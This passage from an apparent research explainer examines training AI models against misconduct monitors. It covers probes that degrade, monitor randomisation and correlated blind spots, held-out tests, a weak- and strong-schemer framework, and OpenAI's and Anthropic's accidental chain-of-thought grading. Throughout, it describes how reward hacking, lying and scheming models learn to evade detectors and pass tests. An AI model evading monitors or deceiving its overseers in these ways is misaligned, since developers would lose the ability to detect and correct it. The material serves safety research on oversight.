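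The test has two limits. First, the new probes' main examples came from the same collection of texts as the training examples, so the result shows that the models still represented harmfulness when they processed those texts. It is weaker evidence of whether a probe would catch the harmful answers that a trained model still writes. Second, the selected models behaved oddly. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, a "bomb dish". At most 1% of the selected models' answers were explicit refusals of harmful requests, and many others were garbled.

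Whether a new probe can recover lost information depends on where the information went. Fel and colleagues describe three possibilities. The information may move to another direction in the same layer, where a new linear probe can find it. It may remain in the layer in a form no linear probe can read. Or training may erase it from that layer. As an example of the second case, imagine two activations that are each either +1 or −1, with equal signs meaning "honest" and opposite signs meaning "dishonest". Each activation is positive half the time in both cases, so no weighted sum of them can reliably separate the two, but their product is +1 for honest and −1 for dishonest. Fel and colleagues found that new linear probes worked in most of their settings, and they propose five levels of monitoring to distinguish the three possibilities.

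Probes can also fail when nobody trains against them. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports results for probes on a model undergoing reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted during training fell only to 0.792. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a faster decline, with probes close to chance after 1,500 more training steps. A correction that needed no new labels restored their performance in all nine cases.

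A fall in a frozen probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to evade it. A developer who uses a probe only as an alarm also needs to recalibrate it as training continues. Recalibrating doesn't create the problem that worries Nanda, because the alarm's output isn't used to train the model. A developer who uses the probe as a reward can run it on a frozen copy of the original model, as Fel and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues did. The copy's activations can't drift, although the policy can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies.

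### Secrecy and limits on testing

Gmail's filters relied heavily on spammers not knowing which features the filters used. A developer can keep a monitor's design just as secret from a policy, but this achieves little if the monitor's verdicts affect the reward. If two answers both pass the tests but one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, the difference comes from the monitor's verdict. Policy gradient training then makes the rewarded answer more likely, without using any information about the monitor's design.

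Training also produces many verdicts from the monitor. The sender in Lowd and Meek's study found a list of words that beat one of their filters after 4,262 test messages. A monitor would judge 38,400 responses in a training run as small as Zhong's.

Mail providers can close spammers' accounts to limit their testing of the filter, without making the filter less effective. In training, every verdict the developer withholds also deprives the policy of a correction. Suppose honest answers earn an average reward of 0.6, cheats earn 1, and a flag subtracts 1. If the monitor checks only a random tenth of the answers, a cheat it would always catch now earns 0.9 on average, which is more than an honest answer earns. The developer could make the penalty ten times as large, which brings the cheat's average reward back to zero. But the expected update is then the same as if the monitor had checked everything,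 including the part that favours evasion. The updates are noisier, so the policy may learn both honesty and evasion more slowly.

**Choosing the monitor at random** has a clearer benefit. Suppose a developer has four monitors and picks one at random for each answer. A cheat that fools only one of them earns 0.25 on average, and one that fools two earns 0.5. Honesty earns 0.6, so a cheat must fool at least three monitors to earn more. With a single fixed monitor, it would only need to fool that one.

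Choosing one of the four monitors at random doesn't hide the others from the policy, however. Over many samples, training moves the policy in the same direction as if the developer had run all four and averaged their verdicts. Attackers beat random image defences by averaging over many draws, and policy-gradient training does this automatically. The developer's main gain is not having to run the other three monitors on each answer. Rejecting every answer that any of the four flags would be stricter, but it requires running all of them and produces more false alarms.

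Randomising a detector's threshold could make lies harder to catch in later checks. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, many lies scored just below the threshold and far above truthful replies, so a stricter threshold would have caught them. If the threshold varied, lies with lower scores would pass more often, so training would reward lies that look more honest to the detector.

Randomness is also useful for retraining. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show that a defender can reach a stable point without Perdomo and colleagues' conditions by choosing at random among all the versions of the detector so far. Regret is the detector's total loss over T rounds minus the loss that the best single detector would have had on the same data. The random mixture is then stable to within

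Regret(T) / T

If the regret after 100 rounds is 5, for example, no single detector would improve on the mixture by more than 0.05 on average. This holds however the data respond to the detector, as long as the update method keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of past detectors, a setting closer to a policy with memory.

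Their guarantee still concerns stability rather than accuracy. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a predictor chooses a number between 0 and 1. The true value is 0 if the prediction is above one half, and 1 otherwise. Ordinary retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. A mixture that predicts 0.5 half the time and 0.51 the other half is almost stable, with an average squared error of 0.255. Always predicting 0.5 for a coin toss would give an error of 0.25, so the mixture is no better than guessing.

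### Monitors with different blind spots

Running several monitors helps if they miss different cheats. If two monitors each miss a share q of cheats, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

q² + ρ · q(1 − q)

Suppose a model starts out cheating in 20% of its answers and each monitor misses 10% of the cheats. Honest answers again earn 0.6, cheats that pass both monitors earn 1, and other cheats earn 0. The last column gives the strength of the KL penalty, β in the earlier three-response example, below which undetected cheating would become more common than honesty:

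| Monitors | Cheats that get through | Share of all answers at the start | Cheating wins if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or two with a correlation of 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.108 |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.1% | 0.093 |
| Two, correlation 0.2 | 2.8% | 0.56% | 0.081 |
| Two, correlation 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.067 |

A second, fully independent monitor cuts undetected cheating at the start of training by a factor of ten, but lowers the critical β by only 38%. It has a bigger effect on a short run, which may never sample an undetected cheat. The chance that 100 samples from the starting policy contain none rises from 13% to 82%. Adding the monitor also raises more false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest answers and these errors are independent too, the pair wrongly flags almost 10%.

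A developer can measure the correlation between two monitors' misses by running both on a set of known cheats. If each monitor misses 100 out of 1,000 cheats and their misses are independent, about 10 cheats will get past both. If 55 get past both, the correlation is 0.5.

This number covers only the cheats in the set, and training will produce others. A better test would be to train a disposable model against one monitor, count its cheats independently, and see how many the other monitor catches. Suppose both monitors caught 90% before training and the first now catches 10%. If the second still catches 80%, its blind spots are mostly different, but if it catches only 20%, it would have added little as a backup. Even this result might not carry over to another kind of misconduct, especially one that nobody can count.

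Researchers can also design detectors to specialise. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compared single probes with sets in which each dishonest example was assigned to one probe. The best set raised the model's honesty score to 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the single linear probe. By contrast, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* found that keeping a group of probes out of training added little when the researchers could fit a new probe afterwards.

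### Testing at the end

The fourth defence is to keep a monitor out of training and use it to decide which model to keep. In MacDermott's example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model and the monitor is right 90% of the time. If the developer discards every model that fails, the one they keep has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with about 10% if they train against a monitor that is easy to get round. But only 18 models in 100 pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average, whereas adding the monitor to training as a penalty takes one.

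A second held-out test with independent errors would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, but the developer would need about 11 runs. If the tests are weak and aligned models are rare, even several may not be enough. In MacDermott's less hopeful case, where one test raises the chance from 1% to 2%, three independent tests of that quality would raise it to only about 7%.

The 50% also depends on the training ideas succeeding or failing independently, which one reply to MacDermott called very unrealistic, because the same community came up with all of them. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. Each failed test is then evidence that alignment is hard:

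| Result | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| The first model passes | 50% |
| The first fails and the second passes | 10% |
| Two fail and the third passes | 1.2% |

A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will always get one, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time, the same as with no test. Real ideas probably fall between these extremes, so developers should trust a pass less after several failures.

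Another reply argued that training on the test can be the better choice. Training may make the test less informative, but it may also make aligned models more common, and what matters is the combined effect. In MacDermott's example, 81% of models are misaligned and fail the test. If training on the test made a share g of these aligned and taught the rest to pass, the chance of an aligned model would be

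10% + 81% × g

This exceeds 50% when g is above about one half, and the developer needs only one run. MacDermott's assumption that the test is easy to evade amounts to setting g to zero.

The reply adds that timing matters, because a model early in training may have to change its behaviour to pass a test that a more capable model could pass by deception. Similarly, a young child may be unable to fake something that an adult can fake easily. The reply also recommends using a good test to find out which training ideas are bad, instead of picking new ones at random. This reveals very little about the test, since six pass-or-fail results contain at most six bits, while even a small training run involves tens of thousands of verdicts.

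### The dispute over held-out detectors

Bronson Schoen wants to keep some detectors out of training so that developers always have a deeper level left to check. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces his exchange with Nanda, in which he complained about the burden of proof and gave two examples: Anthropic originally trained on written reasoning, and OpenAI had to produce a whole paper to show the danger.

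Nanda replied that a model might defeat linear probes but not non-linear ones, or defeat both but not activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He thought outside researchers could easily show that a method hides information, but that they would also have to show that it fails at its purpose or breaks a monitoring tool people need. Written reasoning is clearly such a tool, but he didn't think anyone had yet shown the same for activations, apart from probes that detect misuse.

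Schoen and Nanda disagree partly about how to treat a tool that doesn't work well yet. Schoen wants to protect the last place where developers could look, while Nanda doubts that they can see much there so far. The new probes that worked after training support Nanda's point that one broken detector doesn't rule out others. They don't resolve Schoen's concern, because the researchers had labelled examples of the property they were looking for, and a developer worried about an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have any.

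### Deciding whether to use the flags

Suppose a monitor catches a model scheming. One framework for deciding whether to train on such flags divides the models that a training process might produce into three groups. Aligned models don't scheme, weak schemers scheme in ways that the monitor catches at least sometimes, and strong schemers evade it. The framework assumes that training on the flags eliminates all the weak schemers. If it otherwise favours neither of the remaining groups, then

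P(strong after training) = P(strong) / (P(aligned) + P(strong))

Training may also favour one group. The framework measures this with a coefficient R, the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training divided by the same ratio before. Training leaves strong schemers no more likely than before only if

R ≥ 1 + P(weak) / P(aligned)

Without weak schemers, the chance of a strong one is P(strong) / (P(strong) + R · P(aligned)). This is no higher than P(strong) only if the denominator is at least 1. R · P(aligned) must therefore be at least 1 − P(strong), which equals P(aligned) + P(weak).

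The framework's author gives an example in which 60% of models are weak schemers, at least 30% are aligned and at most 10% are strong schemers. With exactly 30% and 10%, the outcomes are:

| | Aligned | Weak schemers | Strong schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the flags | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| After, if training favours strong schemers (R = 1/3) | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| After, if it favours neither (R = 1) | 75% | 0% | 25% |
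| After, at the break-even point (R = 3) | 90% | 0% | 10% |

In all three cases, training makes an aligned model more likely. The author still would not train on the flags here, because there is little evidence that R would reach 3. The framework thus treats strong schemers as the main danger and assigns no value to removing weak ones, which makes sense if developers can contain any scheming they detect.

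MacDermott's example looks different by this standard. At first, 9% of models are misaligned and pass the test. Discarding the models that fail raises the chance of ending up with a misaligned model that passes to 50%, but lowers the chance of ending up with any misaligned model from 90% to 50%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a detectable schemer could do while monitored.

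The formula also implies that more flags warrant more caution. R has to reach only 1.3 if 20% of models are weak schemers and 70% are aligned, but 18 if 85% are weak schemers and 5% are aligned. These percentages are shares of the different models that training might produce, so many flags from a single model count for less than a few flags from each of many models.

The framework leaves out other options, such as fixing the training tasks that led to the scheming. Developers might also want to keep a weak schemer to study it or to show others the danger. But they might train on the flags despite a low R if they were about to hand important work to AI, since even a weak schemer could then be disastrous.

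Nobody knows how to measure R reliably. The author suggests training against some monitors and testing with others that seem to have different blind spots. One commenter doubted that enough such monitors exist today, and would keep monitors as far from training as possible. The author replied that training on flags can be reasonable for frequent, minor misconduct, such as deliberately doing poor work, because there is little point in watching the same failure repeatedly. The author also conceded that the framework mostly replaces one hard judgement with another, about how well the training would generalise.

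### What developers did in 2026

OpenAI's stated policy is to keep written reasoning out of the reward. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company disclosed that graders had accidentally seen some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, though not those of GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI said it still aimed to avoid grading chains of thought and was improving its processes to prevent more accidents.

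Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* argues that OpenAI's tests rule out only a very large effect. A grader could respond to the reasoning too weakly for those tests to detect and still seriously damage monitorability over a whole training run.

Anthropic had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have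 changed its development process after finding the earlier error. The forum version, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, says the larger exposure significantly reduces confidence that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

A grader that can see the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise incriminating thoughts, so these accidents were not the same as deliberately training against a misconduct monitor. Still, neither company had kept the reasoning as separate from training as it intended. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's August report, raises the subject again under the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

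Both companies' disclosures concern written reasoning. Nanda said that activations usually went unused in early 2026, mostly because nobody bothered to use them. He expected adding probes to the training of leading models to be too much trouble unless the gains were large. A commenter disagreed, estimating that the necessary changes would take a few days at most.
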